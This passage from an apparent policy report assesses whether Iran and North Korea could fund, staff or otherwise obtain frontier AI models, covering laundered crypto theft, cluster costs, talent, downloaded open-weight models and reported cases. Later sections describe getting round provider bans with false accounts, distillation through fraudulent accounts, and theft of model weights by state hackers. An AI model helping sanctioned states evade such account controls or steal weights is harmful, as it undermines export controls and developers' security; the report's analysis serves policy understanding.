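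The money therefore depends heavily on the Chinese financial system. The team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work. Its members have given China the names and account details of several brokers since 2023, and say China gave no sign of having acted. The United States has cut Huione Group, a Cambodian company that handled funds stolen by North Korea, off from its financial system, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group*. But the launderers also move money through organised crime, human couriers and cash, where blockchain tracing can't follow it, according to RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026).

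The laundering after the Binance theft was largely automated. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets within days, and that the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

Even so, US agencies and private companies froze an unusually large share. The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze it, whereas ether and bitcoin have no issuer. In early November the Justice Department put the frozen total at more than $2.7 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil*. By then, courts had authorised the seizure or restraint of $1.2 billion of it. *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026) reports that on 23 November prosecutors were seeking permanent forfeiture of more than $1 billion in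 USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle. An earlier Justice Department forfeiture action, in late 2025, covered only about $15 million.

Returning the money to Binance takes longer. Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that the exchange got its first $27.8 million back in December, less than half a percent of what it lost. This hardly matters for North Korea's budget, because the thieves can't spend frozen coins whether or not Binance ever receives them.

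The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* subtracts about $2.8 billion in frozen coins from the $6.36 billion stolen, leaving $3.6 billion. That is the best available starting point, but North Korea's own income could be higher or lower. Brokers' cuts, fees and later freezes would reduce it. If they took an illustrative 20% to 40%, North Korea would keep $2.2 to $2.9 billion.

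Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands its stolen coins to Chinese launderers almost immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. He said the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If so, North Korea's income depends on the price it agreed with them, and some of the $2.8 billion in frozen coins may be the launderers' loss. But if prosecutors are right that the hackers themselves still control wallets holding nearly $342 million in frozen USDC, the hackers didn't hand over everything.

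### What $3.6 billion would buy

The table below shows the cost of each of the three levels. The second column is double the chip bill, to cover servers, networking and a building. The third is triple the second, in line with the markup Iranian buyers have paid for smuggled chips, though North Korea's might differ. The last column assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used in estimating V3's training cost.

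| | Chips at $30,000 each | Whole cluster | Whole cluster at triple prices | Renting the chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $4.4 billion | $8.7 billion | $26 billion | $700 million |
| Level 2 | $174 million | $350 million | $1.0 billion | $28 million |
| Level 3 | $9 million | $17 million | $52 million | $1.4 million |

At ordinary prices, $3.6 billion would buy 120,000 bare H100s, or 83% of a Level 1 cluster's chips. Alternatively, it would buy a complete cluster of about 60,000 chips, which could finish a Level 1 run in eight months instead of 100 days. At triple the price, it would buy a cluster of only 20,000 chips, and the run would take two years. The $30,000 price per H100 is a rough long-run figure, and a buyer in late 2026 might pay more. Huawei chips for a Level 1 cluster would cost more, about $11 billion.

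A whole Level 2 cluster would cost about a tenth of the stolen money at ordinary prices and less than a third at smugglers' prices. Level 3 would cost at most 1.4%. North Korea could have paid for either from its 2024 thefts, unless laundering took most of the proceeds.

A leading site of 2026 is far more expensive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI site costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The net Binance proceeds would cover 6 or 7% of the site's full cost. Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in total losses to suspected North Korean hacks from 2021 through 2026. That would cover about a quarter of the cost, before subtracting frozen funds and laundering costs.

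The companies that build such sites also spend at this rate every year. Meta told investors in October 2025 to expect $70 to $72 billion of capital spending for that year. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX would use up $3.6 billion in under three months. A North Korean windfall could therefore pay for a single Level 1 run, but keeping up with the frontier would take several windfalls a year, each larger than the Binance theft.

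These sums are very large relative to North Korea's economy. The Straits Times puts the coins taken from Binance at nearly 20% of the country's annual economic output, which implies an economy of about $32 billion. Any such estimate is rough because Pyongyang publishes no national accounts. On that estimate, a Level 1 cluster at ordinary prices would cost more than a quarter of annual output.

### What else stands in the way

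North Korea could pay for some chips without using a bank. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in procurement deals, including sales of military equipment and of raw materials such as copper. The country could pay a Chinese chip reseller who accepts Tether the same way. Payment is probably not the main obstacle to acquiring 290 chips, or even a few thousand.

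But having the money wouldn't make the chips available. A complete cluster of 60,000 H100s would need 43% as many chips as were smuggled into China in all of 2024, by the middle estimate. An order of that size would raise the grey-market price and attract investigators, and someone would still have to get the servers across a border where UN rules forbid all of them. The chips for Level 1 would cost nearly twice North Korea's recorded imports for 2024, which KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, put at about $2.3 billion.

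Renting chips abroad would avoid the need to smuggle them across the border. At $2 per chip-hour, a Level 1 run would cost $700 million, about a fifth of the net Binance proceeds, though a provider taking the risk would surely charge more. No company could lawfully rent to North Korea, and one with 145,000 accelerators to rent out would have a lot to lose. Only a patron state could make the offer, and it wouldn't need the $700 million enough for the money to determine its decision.

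The military also wants the money. In 2024, UN experts said that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Justice Department says stolen cryptocurrency goes to weapons "and other priorities." Adam Farrar, a former US National Security Council official, told The Straits Times that there now seems to be enough for conventional forces too, including warships and drones. These claims rest more on inference than on financial records, because once brokers exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money, it mixes with other income, including nearly half a billion euros from workers abroad.

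The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* lists artificial intelligence, data technologies and electronics among the things North Korean agents seek abroad. The list also includes fertiliser plants, ball bearings and electric tractors, so it doesn't suggest that AI is the top priority. Nor does seeking AI technology mean that North Korea would buy a computing cluster.

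There appears to be no public record of anyone buying AI accelerators with stolen cryptocurrency. The closest is a Daily NK report, based on one unnamed source, that top-end graphics chips were bought for North Korean agencies. There is firmer evidence that hackers pay for ordinary computing. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that Andariel, a North Korean spying group, covers running costs such as virtual infrastructure with ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Virtual infrastructure here means servers rented for hacking, which needs far less computing power than training a model.

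The size of the Binance theft weakens the argument that a cluster would take too much money from North Korea's missile programme. When the country was stealing $660 million a year, a Level 2 project at smugglers' prices would have used up more than a year's thefts. North Korea could now pay for one and still have more left than it stole in all of 2025, provided laundering costs stay modest. Whether it does depends on how much its leaders want their own model and whether anyone will supply the chips.

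### Iran's means

Before the war, Iran earned far more from oil than North Korea has ever stolen. The US Energy Information Administration put Iran's 2024 oil export revenue at about $43 billion. A Level 2 cluster at triple prices would have cost about 2.4% of that. The government was therefore choosing other priorities when it set aside only $115 million for AI, despite having long promised far more.

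Iran is less able to make such a choice now. The US naval blockade must have cut oil income sharply, the government has war damage to repair, and bitcoin mining earns far too little to make up the difference.

Iran also has large reserves abroad that it can't freely use. In 2023 South Korea released about $6 billion it owed for Iranian oil to accounts in Qatar, under an agreement that limited spending to food, medicine and similar goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar agreed to withhold the money. A new deal might free more money on similar terms. That would help Iran's budget by paying for imports it needs anyway, but Iran couldn't legally spend the funds on accelerators.

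## Whether they have the people

A state with the chips, power and money for a cluster would still need engineers who can keep it working on a single training run for months. Papers describe the methods and much of the software is free, but some of the skill comes only from practice.

Meta's engineers published the log they kept while training the language model OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100s in the winter of 2021–22. The run took less than half the computation of Level 3, but over two months hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 servers. When the model's error jumped, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and made smaller changes to the weights at each step. An inexperienced team might let a spoiled run continue for days, or stop a healthy one.

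Before a long run, developers test their choices on small models, and it also takes experience to guess which results will still hold in a model a hundred times larger. Preparing data is easier than it used to be. FineWeb, a free collection of web text from the American company Hugging Face, has about 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. But filtering such text and adding good material in Persian or Korean still take skill.

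A training team can be as small as a few dozen people. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, so separate rotas for hardware, networking and training software need about 15. Data and experiments take another 10 or 20. The paper on OPT, Meta's 2022 language model, lists 19 authors.

### Iran's universities and emigrants

Iran has far more than a few dozen capable engineers. *Migration and Brain Drain from Iran* (Azadi, Mirramezani and Mesgaran, 2020) found that the number of university students had grown from about one million to four million in two decades, and the number of scientific papers about fiftyfold. It argues that much of this growth added little of substance, because the state rewarded publication regardless of quality and the number of teachers per graduate student fell by more than half. It makes an exception for a small group of students at the top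 universities, who get a better education. A training team would want these graduates, but they are also the most likely to emigrate.

According to Iran Daily, Hossein Afshin, the vice-president who announced the GPU farm, told reporters that Iran had risen from 33rd to 30th in the Nature Index. The index counts papers in leading natural and health science journals, so it is a poor guide to AI. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, which studies where leading AI researchers come from and work, is more relevant. Among the top fifth of AI researchers worldwide, most of those who took their first degree in the Middle East did so in Israel or Iran, but Israel dominates the list of leading institutions. This suggests that Iran trains such researchers and then loses them, though the sample for the whole region is fewer than 35 people.

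A search found no count of Iranian-trained AI researchers abroad, or of the share who leave. Across all fields, Azadi and colleagues identified about 110,000 scholars of Iranian descent at foreign institutions, equal to a third of Iran's research workforce. Only about 2% had returned. The share of Iranian students in the United States who go home after graduating fell from over 90% in 1979 to under 10%. The PIE News, which covers international education, reports that more than 110,000 Iranians are now studying abroad, and that President Trump's travel ban is sending the best of them to other Western countries.

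The wars of 2025 and 2026 have probably made Iran's brain drain worse, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. In *Iran’s growing exodus of young talent*, von Hein describes professionals who moved to Turkey to wait for European visas. Nearly 100,000 Iranians were already living there in 2025, before the second war. The long internet shutdown pushed out some people who had meant to stay. Sky News Arabia's *استمرار حجب الإنترنت في إيران يولد موجة "هجرة قسرية"* (2026) quotes an Iranian technology specialist who spent a year's savings on two months in Armenia because he would have lost all his foreign contracts without a connection. Such moves may be temporary, and a state laboratory could get its staff online through the privileged service.

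The bombing also hit universities. Iran's science ministry counted at least 30 under attack, while the British Society for Middle Eastern Studies counted at least 16 damaged universities and research centres (Hearst, 2026, *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*). Hearst also cites Iranian state media reports that an air strike killed Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of electrical engineering, and his family. A ministry official later said 44 scientific centres had suffered about $1.9 billion in losses (PressTV, 2026, *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers*). Sharif University's AI centre was bombed in April, and the university president's open letter lists servers and decades of research data among the losses (Sharif University of Technology, 2026).

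The strike killed nobody on the campus, so the centre's staff presumably survived. If Sharif had installed most of the 200 to 400 H100-equivalents it planned, they have run a cluster of about Level 3 size, which is more practice than anyone in North Korea is known to have had.

### Persian language models

The language models that Iranian groups have published took far less work than a frontier-scale run. Most are foreign open-weight models that researchers adapted to Persian. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of how well models know Iranian culture, covers six Persian models, the largest of which, PersianLLaMA, has 13 billion weights. Its developers trained small add-on layers for Meta's Llama 2. Other models are based on smaller Llama models, the French model Mistral, or Google's older T5.

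PersianMind is one of the better-documented Persian models. Its developers added 10,000 Persian tokens to the vocabulary of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained it on 2 billion tokens of Persian text. By the rule of thumb, this training took at most 6 × 7 billion × 2 billion, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/12,000 of a Level 3 run. *Persian-Phi* (2025), which describes another adaptation of a compact model, says PersianMind matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in Persian reading comprehension.

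The hardware was equally modest where researchers reported it. *Extending LLMs to New Languages* (2024) adapted Llama to Persian on eight V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2017. Together, the eight have about the peak speed of one H100.

Iranian researchers have done more with data. *Matina* (Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaned collection of 72.9 billion tokens of Persian text, released with the code that prepared it. This work gave the researchers practice in one of the skills a large run needs. But the collection is only 3% of the 2.4 trillion tokens that a 70-billion-weight model would be trained on in a Level 3 run, so most of the text would have to be in other languages.

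Sharif's president said that all the university's research was domestic because no country would share its AI know-how with Iran, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. He may be right that Iranians get no training or advice from abroad, but the Persian models show how much they got from foreign weights and papers that anyone can download.

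Adapting existing models makes sense for a group with few chips, so these models aren't proof that Iranians couldn't train one from scratch, but there is no public evidence that an Iranian team has done so at scale. Sharif may have gone further than its published work suggests. According to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, Afshin also promised a large open-source Persian model to reduce dependence on foreign ones, but a search found no sign of its release. In *MELAC* (2025), OpenAI's models beat all the others on Persian tasks, including models tuned for Persian.

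### North Korea's schools and institutes

North Korea selects children who are good at mathematics and science and sends them to special schools and then to its best universities. In 2019, its team came fourth at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Kim Chaek University of Technology came eighth in the final of the main international programming contest for universities. The Olympiad had earlier disqualified North Korean teams twice for suspected cheating. Contest problems take a few hours on paper or on one computer, so success in them is evidence of talent but only weak evidence of the ability to run a cluster.

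Kim Il Sung University has an AI institute, whose best-known product is Ryongma, a translation program for seven languages that has been on North Korean phones since 2021. The Moscow Times, citing NK News, quotes the institute's director, Kim Kwang Hyok, as saying that the country sends "exchange students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia". He also said sanctions are a serious obstacle to cooperation on AI. He didn't say how many people go or what they study. Visa counts wouldn't show how many are students either, since North Korea also sends labourers to Russia on student visas, according to the sanctions monitors' latest findings, reported in 24 Канал's *Маскуються під студентів* (2026).

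North Korea plans to train more people at home. *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* (Lee, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the ruling party's newspaper announced new AI departments at universities. On state media, the institute has shown a researcher using ChatGPT, and it says it wants to build on GPT technology, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

North Korean researchers publish very little abroad. For a study of foreign co-authorship, 38 North searched Scopus, a database of scientific papers, for about 800 terms taken from North Korea's official AI standards and the index of an AI textbook. It found 161 publications with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000. Roughly 70 of the 161 had Chinese co-authors, many at universities in China's northeast, near the border.

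The count misses North Korea's domestic journals and any secret work, but it also includes papers that have little to do with AI, because some search terms are ordinary statistical methods. The two joint papers that 38 North examined closely were about controlling electric motors and recognising printed Chinese characters, neither of which needs a large cluster. A list of papers also can't show what a North Korean might learn on a long stay in a Chinese laboratory, which matters more.

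### Remote workers as a source of money and skills

North Korea also has thousands of software workers who hold jobs at foreign companies under false names. Most live in China. A typical worker borrows or steals an American's identity and applies for remote work. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it switched on, so the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be working in the country.

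The estimates of the scheme's size disagree.

| | Workers | Earnings a year | Implied average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Flare | 3,000 to 10,000 (2023) | about $500 million | $50,000 to $167,000 |
| *Wall Street Journal* film | 1,600 to 3,000 (2025) | about $800 million | $267,000 to $500,000 |

The IBM and Flare figures come from Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026), and the film's come from The Insider's *WSJ: Северокорейские IT-специалисты приносят режиму около $800 млн в год*. Both put the most successful workers' earnings at about $300,000 a year. The film's two figures are therefore hard to reconcile, because nearly every worker would have to earn as much as the best. Either there are more workers or they bring in less than the film's figures suggest. Tom's Hardware's *North Korean fake IT army of 100,000*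 mistakes a count of overseas workers in many trades for a count of IT workers.

The government may take up to 90% of a worker's pay. Even at the lower estimate, one year of the scheme's earnings would exceed the $350 million cost of a Level 2 cluster at ordinary prices, though hackers took more than ten times as much from Binance in October 2026. The crackdown is growing but is still small compared with the scheme. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged 14 people with helping such workers and seized 187 devices, according to *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026). North Korea calls the accusations false.

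Most of these jobs are poor training for AI work. Tom's Hardware lists websites, blockchain software and general web programming among the preferred skills, and says that many workers give their tasks to ChatGPT or Claude and submit the answers. A few jobs are more relevant. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a worker who interviewed with an AI company while a chatbot supplied his answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI development the same day. Some workers also have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property.

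A North Korean worker inside a team that trains large models could copy its training code and its notes on past failures, the closest substitute for experience that North Korea could steal. There appears to be no public case of this. Companies with large clusters also have more reason than most to check who they hire. Amazon says it has blocked more than 2,900 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024 and never hired one directly, although the film's makers found a North Korean worker at one of its contractors.

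The same 38 North article mentions reports that North Korea's military intelligence agency is setting up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers. The article suggests that such places combine skills learned abroad with work at home. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures for the centre's staff or computers, and an agency that specialises in hacking may want AI for hacking and have no interest in training large models.

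### What inexperience would cost

An untrained team can often make up for its mistakes with more chips or more time. If it achieved 20% of peak speed instead of 40%, a Level 3 run would take 200 days on 290 H100s or 100 days on 580. Either state could probably tolerate that. A few dozen good engineers with open-source software could learn by trial and error on a cluster of this size, so a lack of expertise is a minor obstacle at Level 3.

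Level 2 is harder. The same inefficiency would raise the requirement from 5,800 chips to 11,600, and it is doubtful that either country could get even 5,800 past sanctions. Clusters of thousands of chips also have problems that a team never meets with a few hundred, such as network congestion and several failures a day. No group in either country is known to have run thousands of accelerators together, and a team can't practise without the chips. At Level 1 the team would be attempting something that only a handful of companies have done, with no serious practice beforehand.

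Foreign experts could help either country learn faster, but few have a reason to go. MacroPolo found that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are becoming more attractive to leading AI researchers. Both offer high pay without the sanctions on Iran and North Korea or the risk of air strikes in Iran. UN sanctions also prohibit most scientific cooperation with North Korea. Still, desperate specialists have been willing to go there before. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile engineers who were leaving Moscow to work in North Korea. An agreement that ended large training runs might put some AI researchers out of work too. For now, experts are more likely to come from a patron state that sends engineers along with its chips, as Huawei did for DeepSeek.

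AI assistants may be a better substitute, because they are already within reach. Iran's military uses ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for research and cyber operations, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Iran International's *Iran’s military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026). An assistant can write the software that restarts a failed run, read thousands of lines of error messages, or adapt a program to an unfamiliar chip. This would let a small team do the work of a larger one. The developer of a closed model can shut off accounts it identifies, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a laboratory has already downloaded.

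AI assistants help less with work that depends on the particular cluster. Someone still has to find and replace bad cables. An assistant can suggest reasons why a run has slowed down, but the team has to test them on its own machines, and a team that has never seen a healthy run of that size will have more trouble telling which is right.

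## Using models trained elsewhere

Iran and North Korea can use language models without training their own. Chinese and American developers publish weights that anyone can download, and one of the largest open-weight models fits on a portable drive. Running it well takes at least one expensive server, but smugglers already move much larger orders.

### What it takes to run a model

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 860 H100s could do that much computation in 100 days, and eight are enough to run the trained model.

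Most of the saving from running a finished model instead of training one is in memory. Training takes 16 bytes per weight, because the cluster stores each weight along with its corrections and a record of earlier ones. A model with a trillion weights therefore takes 16 terabytes to train, the full memory of 200 H100s. Running the finished model requires only the weights, which users can round to 4 bits (half a byte) each with little loss of quality, so the same model takes 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Real files are often somewhat larger, because developers keep some weights at higher precision.

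| Model size | Memory at 4 bits per weight | H100s (80 GB) to hold it | P100s (16 GB) to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights (Google's Gemma 3) | 14 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | 3 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 336 GB | 5 | 21 |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 500 GB | 7 | 32 |

The P100 is the best chip that North Korean papers mention, and 32 of them would run a model like Kimi K2 slowly. To produce each token, the chips must read all 32 billion active weights from memory, which take up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A P100 reads 732 gigabytes a second. If each chip holds a different part of the model, the chips work one after another, so a single conversation could get at most about 45 tokens a second. The real speed would be much lower, because the P100 has no special circuits for 4-bit numbers and the chips would lose time passing data to each other. Eight H100s in parallel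 have a theoretical limit more than 30 times higher.

Serving many users takes far more hardware. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025 its models generated 168 billion tokens for users, at around 20 tokens a second per conversation. They ran on an average of 227 eight-chip servers, or about 1,800 H800s, nearly as many as the 2,048 used to train V3. Each chip handled about 50 conversations at once.

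At that rate, running 10,000 copies of a model at once would take about 200 chips, and a million copies would take 20,000, more than three Level 2 clusters. DeepSeek is very good at running models efficiently, and a less experienced team would need more chips. An intelligence agency could use one or two servers to run a few hundred copies that sort through documents. A government that wanted AI to do the work of a million officials would face the same chip shortage as one that wanted to train a frontier model.

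### How far behind a downloaded model is

Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Some new releases come closer. HRF reported in 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai performed nearly as well as the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

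A state that can only download models is therefore less than a year behind a paying customer in California, if it has the hardware to run the largest ones. With less hardware, it falls further behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best model a single top gaming graphics card could run matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The measured lag excludes any stronger models that companies use internally and haven't released.

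Training at home would leave either country much further behind. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a Level 3 run in late 2026 using the best published methods might produce a model a little better than DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. A government would use 290 H100s for 100 days to get a model probably more than a year behind the free alternative. It might still want its own model for prestige, or because it doesn't trust a foreign one, but not for the model's abilities.

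A four-month lag between closed and open models can matter a great deal in a field like cybersecurity. If a new closed model is good at finding software flaws, defenders have four months to use it and fix what it finds before attackers can download a comparable model. The lag would grow by a month every month if all developers stopped publishing open models.

### Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea showed its first known chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", at an IT exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built it with Phurunhanul Trading, a local software company, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on an analysis by 38 North. The program translates and answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. A banner at the exhibition called it an "our style" model, a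 phrase North Korea uses for things developed at home.

38 North studied footage broadcast on state television on 17 November and thinks the chatbot more likely runs on an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The footage appears to show a classifier, a program that screens each question before it reaches the model. Users see a warning not to ask "questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions", according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. 38 North reads this as a hint that the model can answer more than its operators allow, as one would expect if they had put a filter in front of a general foreign model.

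A home-trained model might need a filter too, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. The hardware is stronger evidence, since INSS estimates that the GPUs reported in North Korean papers would take decades to train such a model. Running one takes much less computing power, and a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights would just fit on a single P100.

Nobody outside North Korea seems to have tested the program, and the footage didn't show what hardware it runs on. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* points out that the developers may have trained a model, adapted an existing one, connected one to a library of approved texts, or only given one instructions. It also suggests that Chinese companies may have helped, but offers no evidence beyond China's close ties with North Korea. 38 North expects the lack of large data centres to limit North Korea's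 use of the most advanced models.

### The models on Kimsuky's servers

North Korean hackers also appear to be running foreign models on their own machines. On 9 August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians published an analysis of servers used by Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. Genians studied the servers' logs for months and found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models locally.

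The evidence for Ollama includes key files that the program creates when someone first launches it, so the hackers had at least started it. The evidence for GPT4All includes a database that the program creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents. The model can then draw on those documents in its answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Genians warns that Kimsuky could use this to pick out the valuable parts of large volumes of stolen files. The group had also collected Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model, and a Korean guide to extracting text from recordings.

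When a model runs locally, no AI company sees the questions or the documents, which matters to a spy agency. But Kimsuky still used closed models. The same logs show someone writing a technical question in Korean, translating it into English with Google Translate and pasting it into ChatGPT.

Genians found neither large training datasets nor the files that fine-tuning (post-training on new examples) would leave behind. It judges that the hackers were still learning how to build existing AI into their tools. Much of what they had saved was beginner's material from Korean blogs. Genians doesn't name the models the hackers ran, and the logs it describes aren't evidence of how many chips the group has.

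The evidence comes from a single company that sells security software. News agencies couldn't verify it independently, as the blogger cyberwarrior76 notes in *THE OFFLINE TURN*. The details are specific, though, and fit what others have seen of North Korean hackers. Soon after DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China’s DeepSeek AI model* argued that R1 could help Pyongyang build its own model. So far there is better evidence that North Koreans have used foreign models than that they have modified one.

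### What Iran runs, and what it buys

Iran's national AI services also seem to be built on foreign models. Officials described the national AI platform as open source, and most of the published Persian models are foreign open-weight models with extra training in Persian. It isn't clear which models the platform used. An open-weight model would explain how officials could promise a service that works when the country is cut off from the internet, since a downloaded model needs only domestic network connections.

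Using a model trained elsewhere also makes an AI service harder to destroy. The bombing of Sharif University in April 2026 may have ruined scarce chips, but a copy of the weights on a disk at another site would work as well as the original. A basic service for officials could restart on a handful of servers.

Recorded Future assessed in July 2026 that AI enhanced Iran's "asymmetric playbook" during the war, meaning the methods a weaker state uses to avoid fighting a stronger one on equal terms. This claim is about using AI rather than building it, and it fits the earlier *Financial Times* report that Iran's military uses ChatGPT and Gemini, though the internet blackouts limit the evidence for it.

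In December 2026 CNBC reported a connection between Nvidia chips and a satellite that Iran used to watch American bases. According to NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite*, the private intelligence firm Tesari gave CNBC corporate filings and research papers about Chang Guang, the Chinese company that runs the Jilin-1 satellite network. In a July 2025 paper, Chang Guang's researchers wrote that they had trained CGEarthEye, a model for analysing Jilin-1 images, on 16 Nvidia A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China.

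An earlier *Financial Times* investigation linked the network to Iran. Leaked Iranian military documents showed that the Revolutionary Guards acquired one of its satellites, TEE-01B, in September 2024. The satellite photographed bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan in March 2026, before and after Iranian strikes. China's foreign ministry called the report false, according to Aaj Tak's *Nvidia की चिप, चीन का AI*. The US State Department nevertheless sanctioned Chang Guang and three other entities in May for supplying images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to UA.News' *Nvidia chips used to train AI for satellite purchased by Iran*.

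The documents show that Chang Guang, a Chinese company, trained an image model on Nvidia chips and that Iran bought a satellite from that company's network. They don't show that Iran had the chips or the model. Aaj Tak says it is unclear whether anyone used the model in Iran's surveillance or attacks, and Iran acquired the satellite ten months before the paper came out. The documents also don't show that Nvidia broke the law, because A800 sales to Chinese commercial customers were legal for part of 2022 and 2023 and nobody knows when Chang Guang bought its chips. Nvidia says it followed the rules.

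The hardware was sixteen A800s, which together have about the computing power of five H100s. Running continuously for a year at 40% of peak, they would perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the proposed training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that can identify aircraft and ships in satellite images is useful to an army, and the cap would not restrict it. Iran might not even need the model, since it could buy finished analysis from a foreign company.

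### False accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Iran or North Korea, so users there have to hide where they are or use someone else's identity. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned suspected North Korean accounts used to write fraudulent résumés, cover letters and social media posts (Fortune, 2025). North Koreans also used Anthropic's Claude to invent identities and pass coding tests.

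In 2024 OpenAI also banned accounts behind an Iranian propaganda campaign and others tied to CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group connected to the Revolutionary Guards. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranians were the heaviest users of Gemini among government-backed hackers. These reports cover only the accounts that the companies found and chose to disclose.

Bans haven't kept North Koreans away for long. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reported that a state outlet released a video of North Korean scholars learning about ChatGPT the day after the February 2025 bans became public. Park Min-ju, a South Korean specialist, thinks it highly likely that Pyongyang uses ChatGPT under surveillance to train hackers and other IT specialists (*North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*, Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025). Kimsuky's logs, published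 in August 2026, show it still had access.

Someone who opens an account under a false identity can use a frontier model without owning any AI chips, which no downloaded model allows. But the company that runs the model can read the requests, refuse them and close the account, and it may pass what it learns to investigators. A state would therefore be rash to rely on this access for secret work or in a war, and it couldn't easily open a million accounts unnoticed.

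Someone with many accounts on a closed model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. No similar accusation against Iran or North Korea seems to be public. Either country would still need chips for the training, though far fewer than the original developer used.

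### Stolen weights

Stealing a closed model's weights would give a state permanent access to the model. The weights are the product of the whole training run, so a state that stole a Level 1 model would not need the 145,000 chips, the power station or the years of practice. It could run the model on a few servers. Even 5 trillion weights would take up 2.5 terabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of four eight-chip H100 servers. The state might also need the company's software to run the model, but competent engineers could probably rewrite much of it.

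A model's owner could not take the weights back once others had copied them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to copy. A state would not have to steal a model itself if it could get a copy from whoever did.

The best-known study of the risk of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It sorts attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority, and sets out the protection needed against each. According to the study, stopping the top group was not yet possible and would take years of further investment. The second-highest group covers ordinary operations by leading state hackers, each with around a hundred skilled people and a budget of up to $10 million.

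North Korea plausibly belongs in that second group. It has many times the money needed, and in the 2025 Bybit theft, which the FBI attributes to it, the hackers reached a large exchange through one developer at a supplier. Iran has less of a record against such targets, but it has stolen research in bulk. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with taking more than 31 terabytes of academic data, many times the size of a large model, from universities around the world, partly for the Revolutionary Guards.

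Later statements from AI companies suggest that the danger remained. When Anthropic tightened security for its new models in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much defences have improved since, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details.

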